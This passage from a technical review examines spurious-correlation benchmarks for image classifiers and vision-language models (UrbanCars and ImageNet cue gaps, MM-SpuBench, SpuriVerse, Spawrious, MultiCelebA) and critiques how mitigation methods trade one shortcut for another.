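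However, the validation set has only 50 photographs of cartons, so the rise from 30 to 36 points amounts to three photographs. Retraining the final layer with plain ERM changed the carton gap more, from 40 points in the original network to 30. Li and colleagues averaged six runs on UrbanCars but report no repeated runs or error bars for ImageNet.

Most of the other cross-effects are small too. Li and colleagues mark 28 cases where one of the 12 methods widened a gap relative to ERM. In 19 of them, the gap grew by less than 10%. Six of the other nine are carton gaps that grew by four to eight points, equivalent to two to four photographs. EIIL's watermark gap had the largest relative increase, about a third, but EIIL also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images from 76.4% to 71.6%.

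Last Layer Ensemble narrowed all five gaps. On ImageNet, unlike on UrbanCars, Li and colleagues also tested a single final layer trained with all three augmentations. This single layer narrowed every gap too, to 6.7, 18, 66.8, 52.6 and 5.1 points in the order of the table. A developer who knows all three cues can therefore reduce a model's reliance on all of them at once without an ensemble. The ensemble did better on four of the five measures, most clearly on cartons and stylized images.

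### Larger changes when the whole network is trained

The changes are larger when a method trains the features as well. Training a ResNet-50 entirely on stylized images cut its gap on Stylized ImageNet from 69.0 to 4.3 points, but raised its background gap from 5.5 to 7.8. Its reliance on watermarks rose by one measure and fell by another, as the carton gap grew from 40 to 52 points while the watermark gap shrank from 26.6 to 17.3. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 76.1% to 60.2%.

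Results on a second set of photographs cast doubt on the increase for cartons. When Li and colleagues added the watermark to ImageNetV2, a newer test set with the same classes, the carton gap was 70 points for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 40 for the one trained on stylized images, the reverse of the original order. ImageNetV2 has only ten carton images, so these gaps are very noisy. But the average probability given to the correct class, which is a finer measure, also rose more for the ordinary network (53.5 against 40.3 percentage points).

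Several general methods widened the background gap when they were used to train the whole network. Spectral decoupling raised it from 5.5 to 10.9 points, EIIL to 8.7 and LfF to 8.1. All three narrowed the watermark gap by at least a quarter, but their networks were also 6 to 11 points less accurate on ordinary images. The wider background gap may therefore come from weaker classifiers relying more on the background, rather than from a trade-off between the two shortcuts.

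The published figures are not entirely consistent. For example, the watermark gap for a ResNet-50 trained with Mixup is 18.6 points in one of the paper's tables and 12.3 in another, although its carton gap and ImageNet accuracy are the same in both. Differences of a few points between methods are therefore weak evidence.

### Pretraining and the background gap of SWAG

In the comparison of pretrained models, the clearest increase in a gap occurred with SWAG, a family of networks pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images. Li and colleagues compared a SWAG network with one of the same architecture trained only on ImageNet. With linear probing, which trains only a new final layer on ImageNet, the SWAG network had a much smaller gap on ImageNet-R (19.8 points against 50.4) but nearly twice the background gap (10.4 against 5.4).

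Fine-tuning the whole SWAG network on ImageNet reduced the background gap to 4.4 points, below that of the ordinary network. How SWAG is adapted to ImageNet therefore matters at least as much as the pretraining. In a larger SWAG network, linear probing gave a background gap of 7.3 points, only slightly more than the 6.5 points of the ordinary network of that size. These comparisons show that a model can be better on one cue and worse on another. Because the networks also had different training data, the comparisons do not show that reducing reliance on texture increased reliance on the background.

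These models all date from 2022 or earlier. Most assign an image to one of a fixed list of classes, whereas newer vision-language models take an image and a question and answer in words. The newer models' training data are too large and varied for anyone to label every cue, so researchers have to look for shortcuts in the models' answers.

### Catalogues of misleading cues

*MM-SpuBench* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) sorts misleading cues into nine types, including background, co-occurring objects, colour, relative size and viewing angle. It first appeared at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024, and a later version appeared at the KDD conference in 2026. The 2024 version has 2,400 multiple-choice questions about images from difficult variants of ImageNet and from ObjectNet, a set of images of household objects in unusual positions and settings.

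To find images with misleading cues, Ye and colleagues kept ObjectNet images for which CLIP ranked the correct class between sixth and tenth. GPT-4 then listed features of the correct class and of the classes that CLIP had ranked higher, and GPT-4V used these lists to write a question with four options. One picture shows a boot held over a bathroom sink. The task is to identify the item next to the hygiene products, and the wrong options include "a container for liquids", which would fit the surroundings.

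GPT-4V answered 80.9% of the questions correctly, GPT-4o 78.0%, Claude 3 Opus 77.2% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 58.1%. Several small open models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4V did best on co-occurring objects (85.3%) and on lighting and shadows (84.9%), and worst on relative size (67.6%). GPT-4V may have had an advantage because it wrote the questions.

These scores do not measure how strongly a model depends on each type of cue. The questions have no matched versions without the cue, so a low score for relative size could mean those objects are hard to recognise for other reasons.

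*Seeing What's Not There* (2025) more directly compares how well models recognise objects with and without the cues that often accompany them. GPT-4 suggests cues for each object, and object detectors rank photographs by whether those cues are present. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy in recognising objects dropped by 17.9% when the cues were absent. In *SpurLens*, a shorter account of the same method, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues tried several prompts meant to reduce the problem and found none effective.

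### SpuriVerse and its 124 correlations

Yang, Lee and colleagues, in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), started from the 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly out of 55,911 from four existing benchmarks. Asked to explain these errors, GPT-4o attributed 1,717 to a spurious correlation, and human reviewers accepted 194 of those. In one example, a person holds an umbrella in sunshine and the model answers that it is raining.

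For each of the 194 correlations, the team generated ten images with the misleading cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept a correlation if the cue lowered accuracy by at least 30 percentage points for at least one of three models. This left 124, each with the original question and the ten images that contain the cue.

The last check is lenient. If a model were right half the time with or without the cue, a difference of three images out of ten would arise by chance about 13% of the time. The chance that at least one of three independent models would show such a difference is about 35%. Human review makes it unlikely that as many as 35% of the 124 are false, but some may be.

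The comparison covers 15 models, including these:

| Model | Original questions | Generated images with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.3% | 47.2% | 82.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.7% | 41.2% | 76.7% |
| o3 | 31.9% | 50.3% | 85.1% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 50.5% | 83.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 35.0% | 41.6% | 77.9% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

Every model did worse than guessing on the original questions. GPT-4o scored low because the team selected questions it had got wrong. The other models' low scores are more informative because they suggest that different models make the same mistakes. But the ordinary questions are a random sample from the source benchmarks and may be easier in other ways. The generated images without the cue would be a fairer comparison, but the main results don't include them. The newest models tested, o3 and o4-mini, are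 from early 2025, so the scores don't show how models from late 2026 would perform.

GPT-4o's score on the original questions rose from 16.1% to 41.9% when the prompt included a warning about misleading features and an instruction to list them before answering. This is a large improvement, unlike the result of Hosseini and colleagues, but it only brings GPT-4o to about chance level.

Fine-tuning had a larger effect. Yang and colleagues trained two open models on generated images for about 80% of the correlations and tested them on the rest. Qwen2.5-VL 7B's score on the original questions for the held-out correlations rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its score on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. Adding ordinary questions to the training data reduced both the gain and the loss, giving scores of 64.8% and 74.5%.

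Yang and colleagues suggest that the models rely on shortcuts for part of their performance on ordinary questions. The models may instead have learned a new shortcut. In the fine-tuning images, the prominent cue always points to a wrong answer, so a model could do well by rejecting whatever answer that cue points to. This rule would improve performance on the held-out correlations but reduce it on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right.

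Neither SpuriVerse nor the 2024 version of MM-SpuBench tests whether correcting one shortcut makes a model rely more on another. The closest evidence is the fine-tuning results, which show an encouraging average improvement on unseen correlations. But that average pools different kinds of cue, so accuracy could have fallen for some kinds even though it rose overall. A direct test would fine-tune a model against one kind of cue, such as co-occurring objects, and compare its accuracy on images with and without each of the other kinds.

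## Spawrious and correlations between groups of classes and backgrounds (2023–2026)

Spawrious is a set of computer-generated dog images whose only spurious attribute is the background, which has six possible values. In half of its challenges, two breeds share two backgrounds. The training images contain no exceptions to this pattern, so methods that give exceptions more weight have none to use.

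### From prompts to pictures

Lynch and colleagues wanted photorealistic images, more than two classes, and control over which breed appears against which background. Each image starts from a prompt of the form "one [fur] [animal] [pose] [location], [time of day]", followed by fixed style terms such as "cinematic lighting" and "close up". The animal is a bulldog, corgi, dachshund or labrador, and the location is a desert, jungle, dirt, mountain, snow or beach background. There are four options for fur, three for pose and six for time of day (with "bright sunny day" listed twice), which gives 72 prompts for each pairing of breed and location.

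Stable Diffusion v1.4, a text-to-image model, generates a picture from each prompt. It sometimes leaves out the dog, so a second model, ViT-GPT2, captions every picture, and the pipeline keeps only those whose captions contain keywords such as "dog".

The result is 152,064 images, an average of 6,336 for each of the 24 pairings of breed and background. Lynch and colleagues built six challenges from them, with easy, medium and hard versions of both one-to-one (O2O) and many-to-many (M2M) correlation. Each challenge has a test set and two training *environments*, which are batches of images that differ in how often each background appears or which breeds it is paired with. All breeds are equally common, so balancing the classes has no effect.

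### The two definitions

Let *S* be the background of a random image and *C* its breed, and let 1[·] equal 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In a one-to-one correlation, every class *c*ᵢ has its own background *s*ᵢ, with

corr(1[*S* = *s*ᵢ], 1[*C* = *c*ᵢ]) > 0 in training and < 0 in the test set.

In a many-to-many correlation, the backgrounds divide into two sets *S*₁ and *S*₂, and the classes into two sets *C*₁ and *C*₂. For *j* = 1 and *j* = 2,

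corr(1[*S* ∈ *S*ⱼ], 1[*C* ∈ *C*ⱼ]) = 1 in training and −1 in the test set.

The hard versions look like this, with the two training environments separated by a slash:

| Breed | O2O-Hard, training | O2O-Hard, test | M2M-Hard, training | M2M-Hard, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | jungle 97% / 87%, rest beach | mountain | beach / snow | desert and mountain |
| Dachshund | mountain 97% / 87%, rest beach | snow | beach / snow | desert and mountain |
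| Labrador | snow 97% / 87%, rest beach | desert | mountain / desert | beach and snow |
| Corgi | desert 97% / 87%, rest beach | jungle | mountain / desert | beach and snow |

The O2O-Hard test set shows each breed on another breed's usual background. In M2M-Hard, bulldogs and dachshunds swap backgrounds with labradors and corgis.

A classifier that used only the background would be right on about 94% of the training images in O2O-Hard, but on only 50% in M2M-Hard, where a beach background leaves two possible breeds. To tell a bulldog from a dachshund, the network has to look at the dog, but it can still use the background to choose between the two pairs of breeds. A classifier that did both would be right on every training image and wrong on every test image.

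### Nothing to reweight

On average, 8% of the training images in O2O-Hard show the shared beach background. The beach gives no information about the breed, so weighting these images more heavily makes the network rely more on the dog.

M2M-Hard has no such images. Eight combinations of breed and background occur equally often in training, and the other eight never occur. Training images with a beach or snow background therefore always show a bulldog or a dachshund, whatever positive weights the images receive.

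Liu and colleagues, who introduced SupER, measured the worst-group accuracy of several methods on all six challenges. Apart from ERM and SupER, the methods in this table use group labels:

| Method | O2O-Easy | O2O-Medium | O2O-Hard | M2M-Easy | M2M-Medium | M2M-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 78.4% | 63.4% | 71.1% | 72.9% | 52.7% | 50.7% |
| Upweighting | 87.4% | 67.9% | 75.9% | 72.9% | 52.7% | 50.7% |
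| GroupDRO | 86.7% | 67.2% | 76.4% | 74.3% | 55.7% | 49.9% |
| DFR | 79.1% | 64.3% | 70.0% | 76.4% | 58.7% | 54.1% |
| SupER | 82.7% | 80.3% | 83.8% | 87.4% | 83.4% | 79.9% |

Upweighting beats ERM on every one-to-one challenge and exactly matches its scores on every many-to-many challenge, because all nonempty groups there are already the same size. GroupDRO and DFR score differently from ERM on the many-to-many challenges because GroupDRO can still shift weight towards groups with a high loss and DFR retrains the final layer. Neither gains more than six points on any of these challenges.

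*UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (Mitchell, Martínez del Rincón and McLaughlin, 2024) lists average accuracies that show the same contrast for JTT. JTT's accuracy is 16 points higher than ERM's on O2O-Hard (87.4% against 71.3%) but a point lower on M2M-Hard (57.6% against 58.7%).

### What the two environments can reveal

The change from 97% to 87% in the one-to-one challenges probably does not help methods such as IRM identify the correlation as spurious, although Lynch and colleagues expect it to. IRM looks for features for which the same final classifier is best in every environment, and the backgrounds in O2O-Hard meet that condition. The two environments differ only in how often beaches appear. In both, every dog in a jungle is a bulldog, and a dog on a beach is equally likely to be any of the four breeds.

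Methods that align features across environments can use the change in background frequencies between them. CORAL, for example, penalizes differences in the means and covariances of the features. Because breed frequencies don't change between environments, the penalty falls mainly on background features.

M2M-Hard suggests something similar. Its first environment has only beaches and mountains, and its second has only snow and deserts. An alignment penalty discourages features that distinguish the two environments. But a feature that groups beach with snow and mountain with desert would avoid the penalty and still predict the right pair of breeds every time.

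In M2M-Easy and M2M-Medium, both environments have the same four backgrounds, but the pairings of breeds and backgrounds within each set are swapped. For example, the first environment of M2M-Easy shows bulldogs on dirt and dachshunds in the jungle, and the second shows the reverse. Even with the environments pooled, it is therefore clear that the background does not distinguish these two breeds. However, the harmful correlation, between the sets of backgrounds and the sets of breeds, is perfect in both environments. Nothing in the training labels or environments marks it as spurious, so a method needs other information, such as knowledge from pretraining or an assumption about which features are easy to learn.

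### Is many-to-many a separate problem?

Lynch and colleagues argue that many-to-many correlations cannot be decomposed into one-to-one correlations. They give the example of two groups of animal species that live in different regions of Russia and swap regions in winter. No location belongs to a single species, so matching each species with one place cannot describe the swap.

This is true if "one-to-one" means that each background occurs mainly with one class. But the formal definition is weaker, and M2M-Hard meets it. Pairing bulldogs with beaches, dachshunds with snow, labradors with mountains and corgis with deserts gives each pair a correlation of +1/3 in the pooled training data and −1/3 in the test set, as the one-to-one definition requires.

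Treating each pair of breeds as one class and each pair of backgrounds as one value also simplifies the problem. The correlation is then one-to-one with strength 1, as in a version of Waterbirds with no waterbirds on land and no landbirds on water. However, someone who checked one breed and one background at a time might miss this perfect correlation, because they would find correlations of only 1/3 in M2M-Hard, compared with about 0.95 in O2O-Hard.

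The lack of exceptions probably matters more for mitigation than the number of backgrounds per breed. Liu and colleagues also tested Waterbirds with and without exceptions, and the methods that use group labels lost most of their advantage when there were none:

| Method | Worst-group accuracy, 95% aligned | Worst-group accuracy, 100% aligned |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 64.9% | 46.4% |
| Upweighting | 89.3% | 56.4% |
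| GroupDRO | 87.2% | 56.5% |
| DFR | 89.7% | 48.2% |

This is a one-to-one correlation with two classes, yet the same methods fail on it. The many-to-many definition requires a correlation of exactly 1, so the Spawrious challenges always combine shared backgrounds with a lack of exceptions to the correlation. A version of M2M-Hard in which 5% of the dogs appeared on backgrounds from the other set would separate their effects.

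### The first results, from 2023

Lynch and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet and reported average accuracy on the test set. These are the results on the two hard challenges:

| Method | O2O-Hard, ResNet-18 | O2O-Hard, ResNet-50 | M2M-Hard, ResNet-18 | M2M-Hard, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 65.7% | 71.3% | 47.0% | 58.7% |
| GroupDRO | 60.9% | 77.0% | 52.8% | 60.9% |
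| IRM | 63.8% | 74.9% | 44.5% | 60.9% |
| CORAL | 72.2% | 79.7% | 56.5% | 68.0% |
| CausIRL | 71.2% | 80.4% | 56.3% | 68.9% |
| MMD-AAE | 72.6% | 72.7% | 58.3% | 54.4% |

CORAL, CausIRL and MMD-AAE align features across environments. With a ResNet-18, they beat the other three methods on all six challenges, as expected if the environments differ mainly in their backgrounds. With a ResNet-50, CORAL and CausIRL kept their lead on both hard challenges, but MMD-AAE fell below ERM on M2M-Hard. IRM was erratic, scoring 15 points higher than ERM on M2M-Medium with a ResNet-50 but 9 points lower with a ResNet-18.

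Every method scored 98% to 99% on test images with the training correlations. ERM's errors on the reversed test sets also suggest that it relied on the background. On O2O-Hard, its most common mistake was labeling dachshunds as labradors. The test set shows dachshunds on snow, the usual background for labradors in training.

The paper's illustration for M2M-Hard shows a bulldog on snow that ERM labels as a labrador, an error the paper attributes to a correlation between labradors and snow in training. In the published list of splits, however, that correlation belongs to M2M-Easy, and the training data for M2M-Hard includes bulldogs on snow.

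In 2023, no method reached 70% on M2M-Hard with a ResNet-50, and the Spawrious abstract cited this as evidence of the dataset's difficulty. By 2025, later methods had exceeded that figure, and Lynch and colleagues left it out of the abstract of the version they published at an ICLR workshop that year.

### ULE and the 2024 comparison

Mitchell and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 80.4% on M2M-Hard with a ResNet-50. Their method, UnLearning from Experience (ULE), trains two classifiers side by side. The "student" trains normally and is expected to pick up the shortcut. The "teacher" learns the same task but is discouraged from relying on the same features, by minimizing

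λ*L*ᴄᴇ + (1 − λ)‖N(−*g*ₛ) − N(*g*ₜ)‖²

where *L*ᴄᴇ is the usual classification loss, *g*ₛ and *g*ₜ are the gradients of the student's and the teacher's outputs with respect to the features, N scales each gradient to a maximum absolute value of 1, and λ sets the balance. The second term is smallest when the teacher's gradient is the opposite of the student's.

ULE assumes that shortcuts are easier to learn than the real task. On M2M-Hard, the student also has to use the dog's appearance to tell bulldogs from dachshunds, so the penalty pushes the teacher away from some useful features too, which the classification loss has to counteract.

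ULE had the best average accuracy in the paper's comparison on all three many-to-many challenges (90.6%, 82.4% and 80.4%). On the one-to-one challenge O2O-Medium, however, it scored 75.4%, below ERM's 76.6%. Two versions of Mixup also exceeded the 2023 results on M2M-Hard, with 71.2% and 73.0%.

How much ULE itself contributes is uncertain. Mitchell and colleagues trained only the final layer on fixed pretrained features, whereas Lynch and colleagues fine-tuned the networks. With a ResNet-18, ERM's worst-group accuracy on M2M-Hard was 54.9% in the 2024 paper, higher than the *average* accuracy of 47.0% in the 2023 paper, so the training procedure alone makes a large difference. ULE raised the worst-group accuracy to 61.2%, a gain of about six points. With a ResNet-50, ULE's worst-group accuracy was 73.6%, but there is no ERM result for the same procedure.

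Mitchell and colleagues also chose settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data. Spawrious has no official validation set, so they had to form their own. If it included images with the test backgrounds, ULE's settings were chosen using information that was not available for the 2023 methods.

Some of the older scores differ between the two papers. CausIRL's average accuracy on M2M-Hard is 68.9% in the 2023 paper but 71.4% in the 2024 table, which cites that paper as its source. For MMD-AAE, the figures are 54.4% and 66.9%.

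### Average and worst-group accuracy in the 2026 runs

In November 2026, Alavi ran a range of methods on the hard challenges, three times each with a ResNet-50. The groups are combinations of breed and background in the test set, four in O2O-Hard and eight in M2M-Hard. The last row is PEEL with backgrounds and other context edited by an image generator:

| Method | O2O-Hard, average | O2O-Hard, worst group | M2M-Hard, average | M2M-Hard, worst group |
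|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.6% | 55.1% | 61.3% | 34.1% |
| JTT | 79.7% | 53.7% | 63.5% | 26.6% |
| IRM | 75.1% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 35.4% |
| GroupDRO | 89.3% | 80.1% | 65.5% | 40.2% |
| DFR | 87.6% | 71.9% | 72.2% | 44.1% |
| PEEL, generated edits | 89.1% | 73.2% | 75.2% | 46.5% |

A method with higher average accuracy can have lower worst-group accuracy. On M2M-Hard, JTT's average accuracy was two points above ERM's, but its worst-group accuracy was more than seven points lower. PEEL's average accuracy was 75.2%, but it misclassified more than half of the images in its worst group.

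GroupDRO raised worst-group accuracy by 25 points on O2O-Hard but by only six on M2M-Hard, which fits the argument about exceptions. However, JTT's large gain on O2O-Hard in the 2024 table did not recur. Alavi took JTT's reference model after a single epoch and did not tune the method for this dataset.

DFR's 11-point gain in average accuracy on M2M-Hard is harder to explain. Balancing the groups cannot be the reason, because Alavi retrained the final layer on held-out images with the same correlations as the training set, in which all groups were already about equally large. DFR also penalizes the number and size of the final layer's weights. This penalty, or the use of images new to the network, may have reduced the network's reliance on backgrounds.

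Generated edits can help where reweighting can't, because they can place a dog on a background where its breed never appears in training. Finding the right edits was difficult on M2M-Hard because ERM misclassified at most five held-out images per breed. In one run, two of the four suspected cues that PEEL kept were about the dog's pose rather than the background.

On M2M-Hard, ERM's worst-group accuracy is 34.1% in Alavi's runs and 50.7% in Liu and colleagues' runs, although both used a ResNet-50. Ranking PEEL (46.5%) directly against SupER (79.9%) would therefore be misleading. PEEL gained 12 percentage points over its own ERM baseline, and SupER gained 29 over its own.

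### Knowledge from pretraining

SupER's results depend on the prompt it gives CLIP. When Liu and colleagues replaced "dog" with "animal", worst-group accuracy on M2M-Hard fell by 5.6 points. The training labels don't indicate whether the task concerns the dog or the background, and CLIP's guidance supplies that information.

CLIP can also classify the breeds without any training on Spawrious. Alavi gave a medium-sized CLIP model, a ViT-B/16, only the breed names, and its worst-group accuracy was 78.5% on M2M-Hard and 78.3% on O2O-Hard. Its M2M-Hard accuracy is 32 points higher than that of the best trained ResNet-50 in the same paper. The two networks differ in architecture and pretraining data, and CLIP also could not learn the false correlation from the Spawrious training images.

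Mitchell and colleagues achieved the highest worst-group accuracy in these papers by applying ULE to a much larger network, a ViT-H-14 from the SWAG family, again training only the final layer. It scored 94.6%, 88.9% and 90.0% on the three many-to-many challenges. Without an ERM result for this network on Spawrious, it is unclear how much ULE contributed and how much the pretrained features did.

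A transformer architecture alone does not ensure high accuracy on M2M-Hard. In 2023, Lynch and colleagues used ERM to fine-tune a ViT-B/16 pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, and its average accuracy was only 45.0%, below that of a ResNet-18. The later scores are more likely due to the broader pretraining of CLIP and SWAG and to leaving the features unchanged.

### How realistic the challenges are

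Spawrious images look more natural than the pasted composites of Waterbirds and UrbanCars, with consistent lighting across the dog and background. But the model generates both together, so changing the location in the prompt may also change the dog. Spawrious also has no masks marking the dog's pixels, so experimenters cannot replace the background while keeping the dog exactly the same, as they can in UrbanCars.

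As described, the caption filter checks for a dog but not for the right breed, so some labels may be wrong. The two breeds in each pair can't be mislabeled as each other very often, though, because networks reach 98% to 99% accuracy on M2M images with the training correlations, and the background alone would give only 50%.

Lynch and colleagues set the difficulty levels by ERM's performance and give no theoretical reason for the differences. They used O2O-Easy and M2M-Hard in early experiments, then chose the other four challenges from 20 random combinations for each type of correlation. Choosing a split because ERM does badly on it can exaggerate the advantage of other methods. The order of difficulty also varies between networks and training procedures. With a ResNet-50, ERM had a lower average accuracy on M2M-Medium than on M2M-Hard in the original paper (53.1% against 58.7%), and Liu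 and colleagues found O2O-Medium harder than O2O-Hard.

O2O-Medium also differs from the other one-to-one challenges in that its test set shows corgis on snow, a background that appears nowhere in training. An error on these images may come from the unfamiliar background rather than a learned association with another breed.

Tuning adds further uncertainty to the 2023 scores. Lynch and colleagues tuned hyperparameters only on O2O-Easy and M2M-Hard, then reused them on the other challenges of the same type. They selected hyperparameters by accuracy on held-out images that had the same correlations as the training images. This accuracy cannot distinguish a network that recognises the dog from one that uses the background to narrow the choice to a pair of breeds, since both can score close to 100%.

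## MultiCelebA and other face datasets with several biases (2022–2026)

MultiCelebA has several spurious attributes but contains no pasted, coloured or generated images. Kim and colleagues made it in 2024 by discarding portraits from CelebA until gender and age both predicted whether a person has high cheekbones. Other teams have built tests from CelebA with different labels and attributes. When the attributes are gender and age, models trained in the ordinary way rely much more on gender. Mitigation methods' scores depend so strongly on the set-up that they cannot be compared between papers.

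### Which cues a network prefers

To check that networks really learn gender and age as shortcuts, Kim and colleagues adapted an existing test. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, had trained networks on images in which several cues always agree, so that any one of them is enough to predict the label. With *K* cues of *L* values each, they then tested the network on all *L*^*K* combinations in equal numbers and calculated a score for each cue *k*:

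acc*ₖ* = (1/*L*^*K*) Σ Pr[*f*(*x*) = *i*ₖ]

Here *f*(*x*) is the network's prediction and *i*ₖ is the value of cue *k* in the image. A network that uses only one cue scores 100% for that cue and 1/*L* for the others.

Scimeca and colleagues found that, on drawings of simple shapes, three types of network almost always relied on colour rather than shape, size or orientation. On UTKFace, a set of face photographs, the networks relied on ethnicity over gender and gender over age. When ethnicity no longer predicted the label, they relied most on gender. Scimeca and colleagues attribute such preferences to the simplicity of the preferred attributes. A network with 1,200 parameters could memorise the colours of the shapes, while 273,000 parameters were not enough for their orientations. They did not repeat this measurement on faces.

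Kim and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on young women with high cheekbones and older men with low cheekbones. On the other combinations of these attributes, its predictions matched gender and age more often than cheekbones. The main text presents this test as how they found gender and age, but according to the appendix they had already picked both and used the test to confirm the choice. They later added a slightly open mouth and smiling as third and fourth attributes. They found it difficult to add more, even with CelebA's 40 annotations, because candidates duplicated earlier attributes or left some groups empty.

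### How the subsampling works

The training set contains 66,952 of CelebA's 162,770 training images. "Older" here means only that the face lacks the label "young".

| Status | High cheekbones | Low cheekbones | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither conflicts | 44,582 young women | 16,220 older men | 90.8% |
| Only age conflicts | 2,200 older women | 800 young men | 4.5% |
| Only gender conflicts | 2,200 young men | 800 older women | 4.5% |
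| Both conflict | 110 older men | 40 young women | 0.22% |

Gender and age are each aligned with the class in 95.3% of images. The counts also make the two attributes independent within each class, like the background and object in UrbanCars, so the formula for independent attributes gives the correct share of images in which neither is aligned (0.047², or 0.22%), even though these are natural photographs.

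Kim and colleagues fixed the proportions for gender and age, but not for the open mouth. All three attributes conflict with the label in about 47 images (0.07%), nearly a third of the 150 in the last row. If the mouth were also aligned with the label in 95% of images and independent of the other two attributes, only seven or eight images would conflict on all three.

### Results with two attributes

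All methods in this table except ERM and LfF train with labels for gender and age. The last column adds the mouth, for which no method had labels. Each group accuracy weights high and low cheekbones equally.

| Method | In-distribution | Neither conflicts | Only age conflicts | Only gender conflicts | Both conflict | Mouth conflicts too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.0% | 98.2% | 89.2% | 58.2% | 19.0% | 11.1% |
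| LfF | 81.9% | 79.8% | 71.7% | 80.2% | 71.5% | 60.1% |
| Upsampling | 82.6% | 79.8% | 81.0% | 76.7% | 75.6% | 63.0% |
| Upweighting | 83.4% | 79.0% | 79.2% | 80.8% | 78.7% | 63.4% |
| GroupDRO | 83.5% | 81.2% | 81.2% | 76.7% | 74.6% | 61.4% |
| SUBG | 80.3% | 77.1% | 78.4% | 77.5% | 78.0% | 65.8% |
| LISA | 84.5% | 82.8% | 83.2% | 79.8% | 77.6% | 63.1% |
| DFR | 85.5% | 91.3% | 83.6% | 46.7% | 28.5% | 26.2% |
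| Multi-objective method | 84.3% | 82.4% | 85.1% | 81.7% | 82.6% | 70.0% |

ERM's accuracy falls by 40 points when only gender conflicts with the label but by only 9 when only age does, although both attributes are equally well aligned with the label in training. When both conflict, ERM is only 19.0% accurate, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Its 98.2% accuracy on aligned faces does not show that it recognises cheekbones, because a model could classify all of those faces correctly by telling young women from older men.

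With labels for both attributes, every method except DFR scores between about 75% and 85% in all four groups. GroupDRO and simple upsampling perform almost equally, with unbiased accuracies of 78.4% and 78.3%. In-distribution accuracy falls by 12 to 17 points, but part of this loss is probably unavoidable once gender and age no longer help with prediction.

LfF reaches an unbiased accuracy of 75.8% and does not exchange one shortcut for the other as it did on Multi-Color MNIST. A conflicting gender no longer lowers its accuracy, and a conflicting age lowers it by 8 or 9 points, compared with 9 to 39 for ERM. LfF still benefited from labels indirectly, because Kim and colleagues tuned every method except ERM by worst-group accuracy on validation data. Two other methods that train without labels did worse. JTT scored 51.9% when both attributes conflict. DebiAN averaged 66.8% in-distribution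 accuracy with a standard deviation of 34.1 points between runs, so its group scores are hard to interpret.

The paper gives ERM's unbiased accuracy as 63.8%, but the average of its four group accuracies is 66.2%. The same 63.8% appears in the results for three attributes, so it may be a copying error.

DFR barely helps, raising accuracy to 28.5% when both attributes conflict but lowering it to 46.7% when only gender does. Kim and colleagues conclude that the features of an ERM model are not good enough when there are several biases. SUBG's results seem to support this conclusion. The smallest of the eight groups has 40 images, so both methods use 320 balanced images. SUBG trains the whole network on them and reaches an unbiased accuracy of 77.7%, against 62.5% for DFR.

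However, DFR's network had already trained on those 320 images and may have memorised them, which is also a likely reason for its poor results in the first UrbanCars experiments. Kim and colleagues limited DFR to the training set so that no method had extra data. Their results therefore don't show whether the network's features or the reuse of training images held DFR back.

### A third attribute without labels

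The last column of the table is the most relevant to the Whac-A-Mole effect. Kim and colleagues took the networks trained with gender and age labels and scored them on three attributes, which resembles the UrbanCars runs with labels for only one attribute. GroupDRO's accuracy on the hardest group falls from 74.6% to 61.4%.

That fall does not prove that GroupDRO made the network rely more on the mouth, because any network that uses a third cue at all will do worse on faces where that cue misleads. ERM's accuracy also falls, from 19.0% to 11.1%. ERM loses fewer percentage points than GroupDRO (8 against 13), but it started much lower, so the ratio of right to wrong answers is a fairer comparison. That ratio roughly halves for both, from 0.23 to 0.12 for ERM and from 2.9 to 1.6 for GroupDRO. It also roughly halves for all the other methods except DFR, for which it hardly changes. By this measure,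 the mouth misleads most of the corrected networks about as much as it misleads ERM.

The result is different when smiling is the fourth attribute. On faces where all four attributes conflict with the label, ERM scores 6.0%, GroupDRO 29.6% and the multi-objective method 43.1%. The ratio of right to wrong answers halves again for ERM, but it falls to about a quarter of its previous value for GroupDRO and a third for the multi-objective method. This could mean GroupDRO and the multi-objective method increased the network's reliance on smiling.

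Labelling errors could produce the same pattern. If 5% of the cheekbone labels in this group are wrong, a network that misclassifies every face will still score 5%, so ERM's score may have had little room to fall. Comparing each method's accuracy on smiling and unsmiling faces, with the other attributes held fixed, would be more informative, but the paper gives only the accuracy on the hardest group and the overall average. It also has no runs with labels for gender alone or age alone to match the experiments on UrbanCars.

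Kim and colleagues attribute ERM's lower score with three attributes to the smallest group being smaller, and they take their own method's score as evidence that it scales to more attributes. But they tested the same networks as before and changed only how the test images were divided. The results therefore show how the method performs when it is trained without labels for one of the attributes, rather than with labels for all three.

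### The multi-objective method

Kim and colleagues' own method sorts the training images into four groups by alignment alone, as in the rows of the first table. Each group *i* has a loss *L*ᵢ and a weight *w*ᵢ, and the weights are positive and add up to 1. The network minimizes the weighted sum of the losses. Every ten steps, the method also adjusts the weights to reduce

Σ *w*ᵢ*L*ᵢ + λ‖Σ *w*ᵢ∇*L*ᵢ‖²

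where ∇*L*ᵢ is the gradient of a group's loss with respect to the network's parameters, and λ starts at zero and grows during training. The second term is smallest when the weighted gradients cancel out. If they cancel completely, no small change to the network can reduce the loss of every group at once, a condition called *Pareto stationarity*. The first term gives more weight to groups with a *low* loss, the opposite of what GroupDRO does. Kim and colleagues' reasoning is that a network trained on equal numbers from each group soon memorises the 150 images on which both attributes conflict. Their training loss is then low although test accuracy on such faces is poor, so GroupDRO neglects them.

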